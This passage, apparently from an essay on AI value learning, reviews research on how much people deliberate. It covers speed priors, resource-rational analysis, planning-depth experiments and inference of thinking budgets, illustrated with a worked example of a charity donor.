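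But the unrolled model might be right. She may stop at three because she gets bored, and a free weekend might not change that. If she has always been busy, the learner can't tell from her record whether she stops for lack of time or lack of interest. Hubinger suggests that varied training data would reduce the problem with unrolled loops. Here, the learner would need data from some months when she had many letters and plenty of time to read them.

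## How much do people deliberate before they act?

A time penalty favours quick explanations, which is a bias only if people think more than the penalty implies. In the worked example, $S_{Kt}$ favours the heuristic model over the reasoner model by 1,024 to 1. Those odds are right if only about one in a thousand of the people whose behaviour fits both models is really a reasoner. If one in five is, the odds should be 4 to 1, and $S_{Kt}$ favours the heuristic model by 8 bits too much. Nobody seems to have measured this proportion, but psychologists have measured how far ahead people look, when they stop thinking and what they leave out.

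### Brains have cheap memory and slow steps

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger treats the brain as a learner whose prior heavily favours fast algorithms, because brains have plenty of memory but are slow at long chains of steps. He adds that fast computation tends to use less energy, so such a prior may suit anything that evolution has selected for energy efficiency. Fundamental physics seems to be different, because its equations fit on a single page but are very slow to simulate, and physical processes don't seem to involve any of the shortcuts that physicists use.

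This argument suggests that a good model of a person will be fast, but not which fast model is right. Suppose, for illustration, that each step takes a brain ten milliseconds. In ten seconds it can do 1,000 steps in a row, with many operations at once in each step. A program that needs a million steps in a row therefore can't explain a ten-second decision. A program that compares a few charities in 500 steps could, and the argument gives us no reason to prefer one that looks up the latest letter in 5. Yet if the two programs are equally long, $S_{Kt}$ makes the lookup 100 times as likely. The slowness of brains is a reason to exclude programs that are too slow for a brain to run, but not to favour the faster of two programs that a brain could easily run.

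### Choosing how hard to think

Resource-rational analysis offers a way to predict when people will use a quick rule and when they will think harder. Ho and Griffiths trace the idea to Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality. Classical decision theory looks for the best action and ignores the cost of finding it. Resource-rational analysis looks instead for the best strategy for choosing an action, once we subtract the thinking cost:

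$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h} \left\{ \mathbb{E}[U(h)] - C(h) \right\}.$$

Here $h$ is a strategy, $\mathbb{E}[U(h)]$ is the expected value of the outcome it leads to, and $C(h)$ is its thinking cost.

Suppose the donor has three strategies. The charity that wrote last does 60 percent as much good per dollar as the best one. A quick comparison of three charities would raise this to 80 percent, but she would pay \$15 to avoid the effort. An evening of research would raise it to 95 percent, at a cost to her of \$45. If she values a dollar's worth of good at a dollar, the strategies are worth these amounts to her:

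| Size of gift | Latest letter | Quick comparison | Evening of research | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$50 | \$30 | \$40 − \$15 = \$25 | \$47.50 − \$45 = \$2.50 | Latest letter |
| \$100 | \$60 | \$80 − \$15 = \$65 | \$95 − \$45 = \$50 | Quick comparison |
| \$1,000 | \$600 | \$800 − \$15 = \$785 | \$950 − \$45 = \$905 | Evening of research |

She should switch from the rule of thumb to the quick comparison at \$75, and to the evening of research at \$200. Her values are the same throughout. A learner that saw only \$50 gifts would observe somebody following a rule, and a time penalty would make it more confident that she always does. The penalty doesn't depend on the stakes, so it counts against the reasoner model as much for a \$1,000 gift as for a \$50 one.

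Her actual habit is harder to defend, because she gives \$50 every month and one evening of research could improve a whole year's gifts. For the year's \$600, doing the research is worth \$525 to her, while answering the latest letter is worth only \$360. On these numbers, a resource-rational donor who wanted to help the poor would not have kept answering the latest letter for years. Doing so remains her best strategy only if she values a dollar's worth of good at less than 12.5 cents. Otherwise, she must mind the effort more than we assumed, or she isn't using her time well. It may not have occurred to her that she could do the research once and reuse the answer.

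Some apparent errors make sense as ways to save mental effort, however. Ho and Griffiths give the example of people focusing on extreme outcomes when they imagine what might happen. This biases their estimates, but if they can imagine only a few outcomes, it also makes the estimates less erratic. People choosing among three snacks look longest at the ones they like best. That is reasonable if each glance gives them only a rough idea of a snack's value, because a more precise idea of the worst snack is unlikely to change their choice.

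### Recording plans as mouse clicks

These ideas are hard to test by looking only at what people choose. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* explains that many planning strategies can lead to the same decision, and that people's own accounts of how they planned can be incomplete or wrong. Since the 1970s, psychologists have addressed this problem by hiding the information people need and recording which pieces they uncover.

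In one task of this kind, participants guide a cartoon spider through a web. They make three moves, and each stop adds or subtracts 5 or 10 points. Participants have to click on a stop to see its points, and each click brings a three-second wait, which stands in for the effort of thinking. There are eight possible routes, so the final choice can convey at most 3 bits of information. But there are more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of planning steps, and identifying one takes about 31 bits, so most of the information about how somebody planned is in the clicks.

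The researchers compared 95 participants with an optimal planner, which clicks again only when the expected improvement is worth the wait. On average, participants scored 0.92 points less than was possible with the number of clicks they made, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have earned. In 81.5 percent of their clicks, they explored a route that looked at least as good as any other so far. They tended to stop once one route was well ahead of the next best, though the size of the lead influenced them less than it should have.

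A second experiment, with 298 participants, varied where the large gains and losses could be. People tended to check the first stops of several paths when only those stops could have large amounts, and to follow one path to its end before trying another when only the last stops could. In a third experiment, 291 participants could click on any stop in any order, and many went straight to the final stops if the largest amounts were there. No single rule of thumb fits all this behaviour. When the amounts were equally large everywhere, people worked forwards from the start in 92.4 percent of clicks, compared with 75.5 percent for the optimal planner.

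These results are good evidence that people can adjust both how much they think and what they think about, but weaker evidence that they do so in ordinary life. The screen kept every uncovered number visible, so participants didn't have to remember them, and they got an exact score after every round. The donor gets no score and could use a poor strategy for years without finding out.

### How many moves ahead?

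In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied how people plan in their heads. They used a board game like noughts and crosses, but with a 4-by-9 board on which players need four in a row. Their model of a player scores positions roughly by the patterns of pieces on the board, explores the most promising continuations, drops poor ones and sometimes overlooks a pattern. It predicted 41 percent of the moves made by 40 people playing one another, far more than guessing would. Versions that did not search ahead predicted moves less well. In a separate experiment that tracked the eyes of ten players, the squares the model explored resembled those the players looked at.

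Thirty other people then played five sessions against a computer. Their estimated planning depth, which counts the moves of both players, rose by about one move between the first session and the last. Among 1,000 users of a phone app, it rose by about one move per hundred games. The thirty laboratory players gained 90 points on the Elo scale, a standard measure of playing strength. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights.

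The players also moved faster in later sessions, even though they were planning further ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experts recognise important patterns more readily, which lets them evaluate more positions in the same time. This bears on an old debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead, which Gobet and Waters (2023) discuss in *Searching for answers*. If recognising patterns helps people look ahead, a quick decision isn't good evidence that they did little planning.

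Time pressure makes people plan less. Thirty players had a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, and their estimated planning depth was about 0.6 moves greater at 20 seconds than at 5. They didn't play any better with more time, however, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns, judging by the model. A learner that inferred a player's planning depth from hurried games would therefore underestimate how far the same player looks ahead in slower games.

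The model's estimates of changes in depth are more reliable than its estimates of absolute depth. The model fits people best with a depth of 4 to 6 moves, but the players' own accounts and some earlier studies suggest fewer. The difference may arise partly because the model often keeps searching after its choice has settled, whereas people tend to stop. When van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule for stopping early, the estimated depth fell, but they could not determine from the players' choices how early the rule should stop the search. Estimated depth still increased with practice under a range of stopping rules.

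Looking five moves ahead also doesn't require examining every five-move sequence. From an empty board of 36 squares there are about 45 million such sequences, so examining them all, at one step each, would add 25 bits to a model's time penalty under $S_{Kt}$. A selective search of 100 positions would add less than 7. The reasoner model in the worked example examined every sequence, so its time penalty was much larger than that of a realistic model of a person. The realistic model, however, needs some extra length to specify which moves look promising.

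People also seem to ration their thinking outside the laboratory. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) reports that players spend longer on positions where further thought is more valuable. In related work on chess, stronger players do this more.

### Refusing to look past a loss

People don't always stop thinking at a sensible point. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen, using two keys and planning two to eight moves at a time. Some moves led to a large loss but opened the way to a gain of 140 points. The loss was 140 points for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third. The first group could always avoid the loss without lowering their score, because another route was equally good. For the other groups, avoiding it often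 meant giving up points.

The volunteers clearly planned. A model in which people examine every sequence to the end matched 77 percent of their choices. A version that let people stop looking early fit better still, and far better than a model of habit, in which people repeat whatever has been rewarded before. But 40 of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop looking after a large loss than elsewhere in a sequence, which Huys and colleagues call pruning. They pruned about as much when it lost them points as when it didn't.

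That is hard to reconcile with resource-rational analysis, because people who weighed the benefits of pruning against its drawbacks would have pruned less when it lost them more points. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex. They also found a second reflex. One box often led to a large gain, but only for people with at least two moves left. With one move left, volunteers still went there about 40 percent of the time, losing 20 points when they could have gained 20. A model with both reflexes matched 91 percent of choices.

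The reflex to prune can look like a strong dislike of losing. Somebody who stops at a loss of 100 and never sees the gain of 140 after it acts like somebody who sees both but feels the loss as if it were 240. Huys and colleagues therefore tested whether such a dislike could explain the results. The volunteers seemed to mind losses about 1.4 times as much as they liked equal gains, but this didn't account for the pruning. A learner that assumed everybody looks all the way ahead would have overestimated how much these people hated losing.

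### Shallow behaviour without a time penalty

People can also save effort by simplifying a problem before they start planning. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) asked 161 people to navigate twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles in a new arrangement, and then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. In their model, people choose the simplified version of the maze with the highest score, which is the value of the resulting plan minus the number of obstacles included. Each extra move also lowers the score by one point, so an obstacle is worth including only if ignoring it would add more than one move.

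The model predicted people's ratings. To check that people weren't just remembering whatever was close to their path, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some important obstacles were far from the best route. The model also predicted which obstacles 78 people could recall from these mazes. It still explained their answers after the researchers accounted for what other people remembered after only looking at the same patterns, or after following a trail of breadcrumbs without planning. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on this model to infer what people fail to notice from how they behave.

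A program that computes the ideal simplification can be much slower than the person it describes. With seven obstacles, Ho and colleagues' program plans separately for all 128 possible selections, which adds 7 bits to its time penalty under $S_{Kt}$ compared with planning once. The optimal planner for the spider task has more than four billion possible states of knowledge, and a program that visited each of them once would incur a penalty of about 32 bits. Neither group of researchers thinks that people do these calculations. But a learner with a time penalty might reject the model that best predicts people because of calculations that only the model has to do, unless the learner could find a faster approximation.

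Ho and colleagues interpret the penalty in the maze model as the length of a program that describes the simplified maze, rather than as a penalty on time. Other researchers have shown that limits of this kind can produce rules of thumb and habits. *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) models heuristics as approximations that people learn with limited resources, and connects this with minimum description length, the principle of preferring the shortest overall account of the data.

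In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) developed a model that learns to compare two options while using its computational resources efficiently, with no heuristics built in. If the model is given the attributes' order of importance, it learns to decide by the most important one alone. If it is given only that each attribute counts in an option's favour, it learns to weight them equally. With neither piece of information, it learns a separate weight for each attribute. In three experiments, the vast majority of participants used a heuristic whenever that was the best strategy for someone with limited resources. Binz and colleagues describe earlier evidence on heuristics as mixed, with most of the support coming from experiments in which information was costly to obtain.

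Relying on one reason doesn't always change the decision. Suppose the donor thinks a charity deserves 4 points for saving lives cheaply, 2 for publishing its accounts and 1 for being local. Each attribute is worth more than all the later ones combined, so she can check them in order, stop at the first difference between two charities, and always make the same choice as if she had added up the points. A learner can't infer which method she uses from her choices alone. If the points were 4, 3 and 2, the two methods would lead to different choices between a charity with only the first attribute and one with only the other two.

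Habits can arise from a charge for length as well. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, built an artificial agent with a default policy $\pi_0$ and a control policy $\pi$ that can override it. The agent learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \lambda\left[L(\pi_0) + L(\pi \mid \pi_0)\right],$$

where $R$ is its total reward, $L(\pi_0)$ is the description length of the default policy, and $L(\pi \mid \pi_0)$ is the extra length needed to describe what the agent does, given that default. The number $\lambda$ sets how much length matters.

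In one simulation, a cue told the agent which of two places to go to, and one place came up more often. The intact agent learned to reach both. When the researchers removed the control policy, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the more common place. Patients with frontal brain damage make similar mistakes, often going somewhere familiar when asked to go somewhere new. In another simulation, the agent had to name the colour in which a word was printed. Its default policy read the word instead, because reading had been the more common task.

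The default policy became habitual because a policy that ignores the cue is simpler to describe. Neither habit saved any time, because the two policies run on networks that have the same structure and receive the same information.

In this model, the length penalty applies to the agent's own policy, but a value learner with a description-length prior can make a similar mistake about somebody else. Suppose the donor answers the latest letter except after an earthquake, when she compares relief charities. Describing this exception takes 30 extra bits, and each gift she makes after an earthquake adds 6 bits of evidence for it. The learner will therefore model her as somebody who never compares charities until she has given after more than five earthquakes, even though its prior does not penalise running time.

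### When the costs are free to vary

Critics of resource-rational analysis object that it can fit almost any behaviour if we are free to adjust the penalties on computation. Given the numbers in the donor example, answering the latest letter for a whole year is a poor strategy. It becomes the best one if we suppose that comparing charities takes her more than eight times as much effort, or that she values a dollar's worth of good at only 12 cents. Both assumptions predict the same gifts, but she would be very glad to have an assistant do the comparison for her under the first and would hardly care under the second.

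The objection applies less to the laboratory experiments, because the researchers set the rewards themselves. In the spider task, the optimal planner had one main adjustable number, the cost of a click, while the rival models built from rules of thumb had between three and nine. The researchers also tested each model on data they had not used to fit it. Across the spider task and a similar road-trip planning task, the optimal planner predicted people's behaviour better than flexible combinations of rules in seven of eight conditions.

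Even there, the researchers did not fix all the penalties in advance. When participants worked forwards more often than the optimal planner would, the researchers added a bias towards working forwards, suggesting that people find it harder to think about events out of order. That may be true, but it also explains a failed prediction by adding a new penalty. Somebody could defend pruning in the same way, by saying that a reflex takes less effort than deciding each time whether to look past a loss. To be convincing, these explanations need to predict something new, such as how people will behave when the supposed penalty changes.

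A value learner has a harder task than these researchers, because it has to infer the rewards as well as any penalty on thinking. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that if it assumes the person uses limited resources well, it may mistake what evolution favoured for what the person wants. Evolution shaped many of our mental shortcuts, so the goal they serve most efficiently may be one that the person doesn't have. For example, helping anyone who asked may once have been an easy way to gain allies in a small group. The donor's habit would then look like an efficient way to improve her reputation, even if she doesn't care what others think of her. An assistant that accepted this explanation would send her money wherever the most people would notice.

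## Can a learner estimate a person's thinking cost instead of assuming it?

A value learner doesn't have to decide in advance how hard the donor thinks. It can treat the amount of thinking as another unknown and infer it along with her reward function. For each reward function $R$, the learner averages over possible budgets $\beta$, where a budget is the number of steps of thought she takes before she acts:

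$$P(D \mid R) = \sum_{\beta} P(D \mid R, \beta)\,P(\beta).$$

By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a learner that allows every possible planner still can't determine what a person values, so the designer has to choose one planning method and leave only its computation budget unknown. Some observations can then distinguish a person who doesn't care about an outcome from one who cares but does little thinking. Suppose that in some months the donor receives a free table comparing charities. In the other months she answers the latest letter, which we would expect whether she doesn't care about the poor or cares but won't do the research, so those months provide no evidence either way. With the table, suppose she would pick the most effective charity nine times out of ten if she cared, but only one time in ten, by coincidence, if she didn't. Each time she picks it, the learner gains about 3.2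 bits of evidence that she cares.

### Budgets of unknown size

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the idea with an agent in a maze. The agent walks to a blue star when it is the only star, and to an orange star when both are easy to find. In another maze, the best route to the orange star is no longer than before but is harder to work out, and the agent goes to the blue star instead. Noisy rationality can't explain the change, because under that model the probability of an action depends only on the action's value, which is the same in both mazes.

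An example with invented numbers shows how summing over budgets helps. Suppose the blue star is always in view, while finding the orange one takes 2 steps of search in the easy maze and 8 in the hard one. The agent heads for the best star it has found nine times out of ten, and the learner gives equal weight to budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. The learner sees the agent pick orange in the easy maze and blue in the hard one. If the agent prefers blue, the probability of these two choices is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ on any budget. If it prefers orange, the probability is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ on a budget of 2 or 4 and $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ on a budget of 8 or 16, which averages 0.45. The learner therefore favours orange by 5 to 1. Under noisy rationality, the agent would pick orange with the same probability in both mazes, so one choice of each colour would leave the learner with a tie.

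Knowing the budget also changes how an assistant should help. An assistant that thought the agent preferred blue would leave it alone, whereas Jacob and colleagues suggest giving the agent a hint about which way to turn at the start.

Jacob and colleagues sum over budgets without running the planner separately for each one. They use anytime algorithms, which can stop at any step and still give an answer. Each step builds on the last, so a 16-step search also produces the results of the shorter searches, and trying every budget up to 16 takes no longer than trying 16 alone.

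Jacob and colleagues simulated agents with thinking budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps in mazes with five exits, then tried to recover both the budgets and the reward at each exit. Their method predicted 44 percent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 percent for noisy rationality and 16 percent for a model that fixed every budget at 20. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly, and they attribute its remaining errors to the rewards it inferred. This is a warning for value learning, because the method inferred rewards less accurately than budgets even though the agents behaved exactly as its model assumed.

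The method and its rivals score closer together on data from people. In one game, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out, and the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will interpret a word. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the method identified the speaker's colour 84.0 percent of the time, against 83.9 percent for noisy rationality. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, it did slightly worse. In chess, it predicted 44.2 percent of moves, against 43.8 percent for an established method that adjusts how far players trust their search over their first instinct. The inferred budgets were still plausible. They were larger for stronger chess players, for people facing stronger opponents and for slower games, and the weakest pairs in the colour game seemed to use words only literally.

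Neither game tests whether the method can discover what a person values. Jacob and colleagues assumed that chess players want to win, and estimated the value of positions from about six million moves before they fitted any budgets. In the colour game, the only uncertainty about a speaker's goal was which of three colours they meant.

Varying the difficulty of the mazes lets the learner distinguish an agent that wants little from one that thinks little, but only if the agent wants the same things in easy and hard mazes. An agent that liked stars that are easy to find would behave like one with a small budget. The learner therefore has to assume that a star's reward doesn't depend on how hard it is to find.

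Difficulty can also come from uncertainty. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who choose between two options without knowing all the facts. Their preferences are defined by how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other. The paper proves that these preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, even if people don't decide optimally. If the evidence for a charity is overwhelming, almost any donor will approve of it, so the learner finds out little about how much a particular donor minds backing a failure.

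### Goals inferred from failed plans

A person who can do only a little planning may fail to get what they want, and a learner that expects competence can then conclude that they never wanted it. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a learner to avoid this mistake. Their main example is a maze with three gems and some locked doors, in which each key works only once. An agent that wants the blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys first, and can then no longer reach the gem.

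In this model, the agent explores a limited number of states, heads towards a promising one, and plans again when its plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Opening the wrong door is therefore what a short-sighted agent would do if it wanted the blue gem. The learner keeps several guesses about the agent's goal and plan, extends each plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, and drops guesses that don't match the agent's moves.

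In a small pilot, eight people watched ten journeys, six of them flawed, and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their judgments correlated with the learner's inferences at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a learner that assumed noisy rationality. When an agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed, the noisy-rationality learner kept inferring that the agent wanted the gem it had first seemed to want, because in that learner's model accidentally undoing a move is fairly likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their learner on routes by five people. Three quarters of the way through a route, it identified the right gem 79 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

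Modelling a limited planner also saves the learner time. In the gem maze, this learner visited about 2,100 states on average, while standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning visited 250,000 without finding a way to reach the gems. Under $S_{Kt}$, that difference amounts to nearly 7 bits. So a time penalty can favour modelling a person as a limited planner rather than a perfect one.

The order of the agent's moves breaks the tie here, since even a wrong turn towards the blue gem suggests that the agent wants it. The learner must assume that the agent regards getting stuck as a failure and keeps one goal throughout, taken from a short list that leaves out goals such as opening doors for enjoyment.

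### Measuring the cost of looking ahead

*Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs* (Felso, 2024) estimates each person's thinking cost from their clicks in a version of the spider task. The first stops were worth at most 4 game dollars and the last ones up to 48, so somebody who checked only the first stops was ignoring most of the money. Felso asked what thinking cost would make such behaviour sensible.

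The model gives each person an effort weight, which applies to every click, and a depth weight, which is multiplied by how many moves ahead the clicked stop is. Three more weights apply to the distance the cursor travels, departures from searching forwards, and departures from searching backwards. The learner assumes that people click, with some randomness, when the expected improvement in their route is worth the total cost. It then looks for the weights that best predict each person's clicks.

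To test the method, Felso imposed charges on 335 participants by making them wait after each click. One group, for example, waited 7 seconds after checking a first stop, 12 after a stop two moves ahead and 17 after a final stop. Everyone also played some rounds without waiting. With the waits, average clicks per round fell from 3.6 to 1.7, and people with a larger depth charge checked fewer of the distant stops. Using the inferred weights from both kinds of round, Felso could tell whether a person's depth charge was high or low with 70 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy for the effort charge was 51 percent. This may not be a flaw in the method, because raising the effort charge didn't reliably reduce people's clicks.

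The clicks don't show exactly what people want to avoid. In an earlier experiment with 122 participants, the model with all five weights fitted the group best. But when Felso compared models person by person, a model containing only cursor distance was most often the best fit. It fitted about 19 percent of participants best, and they may have minded moving the mouse more than looking ahead. In another study, the inferred weights did not predict people's answers to questionnaires about planning and life satisfaction, so it is unclear whether the weights measure anything that lasts beyond the game.

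The clicks also don't fully separate the cost of thinking from what a person values. Someone who finds it tiring to think about the future could easily look like someone who doesn't care about it. Felso added two differences in what people value to the model: how steeply they discount later rewards and how much they dislike risk. The enlarged model scored better on a standard measure of fit, but its simulated behaviour didn't match what participants did. An abstract from the same line of research, *Measuring the costs of planning*, suggests that a high cost of considering future outcomes may be associated with present bias, the tendency to neglect long-term consequences.

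If participants in an experiment want the money, a learner that has the payoffs can estimate their thinking cost from the clicks they didn't make. We could also record which pages of a charity comparison a donor opens, but the learner wouldn't have a measure of how much she values finding a better charity. If she closed a page early, it could mean either that she finds reading hard or that she doesn't much mind which charity she chooses.

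### Temptation and false beliefs

People can also fail to get what they want because they give in to temptation or believe something false. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer temptation and false beliefs together with preferences. Their agents discount a reward $d$ steps away by dividing it by $1 + kd$. If $k = 1$ and each step is a day, an agent takes \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, but prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30.

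One agent in their examples sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Another foresees that it would do the same and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An agent that preferred donuts would have little reason to take the detour, so the detour is strong evidence about what the agent wants. When an agent had chosen donuts on two trips and taken the detour to the café on a third, the learner inferred a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the café. A learner without a model of temptation inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café trip as noise. If a noodle shop along the detour is closed, the agent may instead have taken that route because it wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

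Evans and colleagues used people's judgments as their standard. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 percent thought the agent preferred the café, which is too even a split to strongly support the learner. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human opinion. Their method also assumes that the agent's real preferences are the ones it has before discounting.

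*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) models a person as a quick, automatic system 1 and a deliberate system 2, each with its own reward function. System 2 chooses the action, but overruling system 1 has a control cost of $\psi$ times the system 1 reward lost. Suppose a donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. Choosing the kale loses 1 unit of system 1 reward, so the kale scores $1 - \psi$ and the donut scores −1. The person therefore chooses kale only if $\psi$ is at most 2.

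Planning ahead makes kale easier to choose, because system 1 discounts the future more steeply than system 2. In his simulation, Peysakhovich sets $\psi$ at 5 and multiplies rewards by 0.6 per step for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2. If we treat each step as a day, this person would order a donut for today or tomorrow but kale for any later day.

He simulated such people starting from every position on a grid that contained both snacks. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred that they liked donuts, because those who started near a donut ate it. An assistant relying on that inference would bring them a donut rather than nothing. The corrected method inferred that only system 1 liked donuts, but it still depended on an accurate model of system 1. When the simulated people's system 1 expected to be overruled, a learner that assumed it didn't made the same mistake as the standard method.

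Both of these methods use the person's distance from the temptation to break the tie. Peysakhovich still assumes, explicitly, that system 2's reward function represents what the person truly wants. Many of us would agree when it comes to diets. But suppose a shopper walks around a supermarket to avoid a charity bell ringer, and gives if he meets one. On Peysakhovich's assumption, the detour could express his real values and the gift would be a lapse, so a good assistant would help him avoid the ringer. We might well think the opposite if he avoids the request because he knows it will make him care.

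### What drivers overlook

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* applies the maze model of Ho and colleagues to driving. Simulated drivers plan with a simplified picture of the road and have biases, such as a tendency to ignore ice. In a simple grid world, the learner recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well. It did worse on parked cars, because crashing into one was penalised so heavily that drivers tended to notice them whatever their bias.

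A driver who crosses an ice patch may like ice or may not have noticed it. To test the first explanation, the researchers let standard inverse reinforcement learning add a bonus for driving on ice. The resulting policy was more erratic than the original, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and mostly used one ice patch where the original had used two about equally. Overlooking the ice was therefore the better explanation, at least among the explanations the researchers allowed, since a reward function that specified every move would have fitted perfectly.

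They then used ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless-car company. A trained program drove the car under study, while the other vehicles followed the recorded paths of people's driving. The learner recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 short drives each, about 12 minutes of driving per driver, but it has not yet done so for a human driver.

The researchers supply the reward function, so this method doesn't have to separate what a person wants from how they think. The researchers also fix the thinking cost at one unit of reward per object and estimate only the biases. A driver who overlooks a cyclist and a driver who doesn't care about cyclists could pass equally close, and the learner would attribute both passes to attention.

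### How long a choice takes

Timing offers evidence even when nobody can see the person's search. The drift-diffusion model, which is standard in psychology, treats a choice between two options as a running total of noisy evidence. The total drifts at an average speed $v$, the difference in value between the options, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold $b$ on either side. A high threshold represents a cautious person who thinks for longer. The probability of choosing the better option is

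$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2bv}}.$$

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices reveal only the product $bv$. The average response time, $b\tanh(bv)/v$, depends on $b$ and $v$ in a different way.

Suppose two donors choose between the same pair of charities. One cares a lot about the difference but decides on little evidence, with $v = 2$ and $b = 0.5$. The other cares much less but waits for much more evidence, with $v = 0.5$ and $b = 2$. Both pick the better charity 88 percent of the time, so a learner can't infer who cares more from their choices alone. But the second donor takes 16 times as long on average, so a learner that records many choices and their times for each donor can estimate both $v$ and $b$.

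Echenique and colleagues study a harder case, in which each of many anonymous people may make only one choice. Suppose a quarter of donors strongly prefer charity A, with $v = 2$, and the rest slightly prefer charity B, with $v = 0.5$ in the other direction. If everyone's threshold is 1, about 55 percent choose B, although the average preference favours A. Donors who prefer A answer in about half the time the others take, so a learner can infer that their preference is stronger. Echenique and colleagues prove that a learner with response times can recover the average preference as the data grow, provided that everyone has the same threshold, which the learner doesn't need to know in advance.

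The researchers tested this on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. Their estimate reached 0.998 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the direction of the average preference, while a method that used only choices levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is small, and the researchers had to calculate the "true" average from each person's choices. Standard datasets of people's comparisons between language model answers don't yet include response times, and the researchers recommend recording them.

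Economists who infer preferences from noisy choices usually have to assume a particular distribution for the noise. *Time will tell* (2018) gives another reason to use timing by showing that response times can replace that assumption. It proves that its response-time test identifies all preferences correctly if any of several standard models, including drift-diffusion models, produced the choices.

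The shared threshold is a strong assumption about how people think. If some people are hastier than others, the learner will mistake their haste for strong preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses simulated data with a similar problem to test a method for learning preference strength. In these data, response times vary systematically between sources while the underlying preferences stay the same.

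Even with a separate threshold for each person, a learner would misjudge the original donor's preferences. In the basic drift-diffusion model, someone who thinks little and has only a weak preference chooses almost at random. The donor, however, answers the latest letter quickly and every time, and the model can produce choices that are both fast and consistent only with a large drift rate $v$. A learner using the model would conclude that she strongly prefers whichever charity wrote last. To represent a habit, the model would need an extra feature, such as evidence that starts close to one threshold before she has considered anything.

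### How the time penalty comes back

Every learner that estimates a budget needs a prior over budgets, $P(\beta)$, and a prior that favours small budgets acts as a time penalty. The table shows how much more each of four priors penalises an explanation in which a person takes 1,000 steps than one in which they take 20.

| Prior over budgets | Penalty for 1,000 steps compared with 20 |
|---|---|
| Equal weight for every budget up to 1,000 | 0 bits |
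| Weight inversely proportional to the budget, as in the Levin prior | 5.6 bits |
| The prior that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use | 67 bits |
| One bit per step, as in the linear-time cost | 980 bits |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a planner who, after exploring each state, has a 95 percent chance of being willing to continue, and who stops the second time they are unwilling. The most likely budget is then 18 or 19 states. The model also penalises smaller budgets, by about 2 bits for a budget of one state. For large budgets, each extra state adds about 0.07 bits, so the penalty grows in proportion to the time, as it does under $KT$. They chose this shape because long planning takes effort for the person, but the learner's arithmetic is the same as if the designer had penalised slow explanations. But the penalty applies separately to each stretch of planning, so a person who stops and plans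 again can still think a great deal in total.

This kind of penalty doesn't always make people's aims look shallower. A learner that expects little thought treats a failure as weaker evidence against a preference, but it also treats a success as weaker evidence for one. In the star example, equal weights for the four budgets gave odds of 5 to 1 that the agent preferred orange. Weights inversely proportional to the budgets raise the odds to 7.4 to 1, because they make it more likely that an agent who wanted the orange star would fail to find it. If the learner instead sees only one choice, in which the agent finds the orange star in the hard maze, equal weights give odds of 5 to 1 that it wanted orange. The penalised weights give only 2.6 to 1, because they make it more likely that the agent found the star by chance.

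The other methods also make prior assumptions, even where they aren't written as penalties. Felso gives equal weight to six values of each cost weight, from 0 to 10. Since none is negative, the learner can't infer that someone enjoys planning. Evans and colleagues use uniform priors over beliefs, noise and discounting, but their agents have no thinking budget, so when someone errs because they thought too little, the learner attributes the error to temptation, ignorance or noise. Peysakhovich fits reward functions without a prior over budgets, and both of his systems work out optimal plans, even system 1, which is meant to be the quick one. In the Waymo scenes, the learner considers only drivers who attend to exactly one other vehicle. With 15 vehicles, this reduces the possibilities to calculate from 32,768 to 15, but the learner can never infer that a driver was watching two cars at once.

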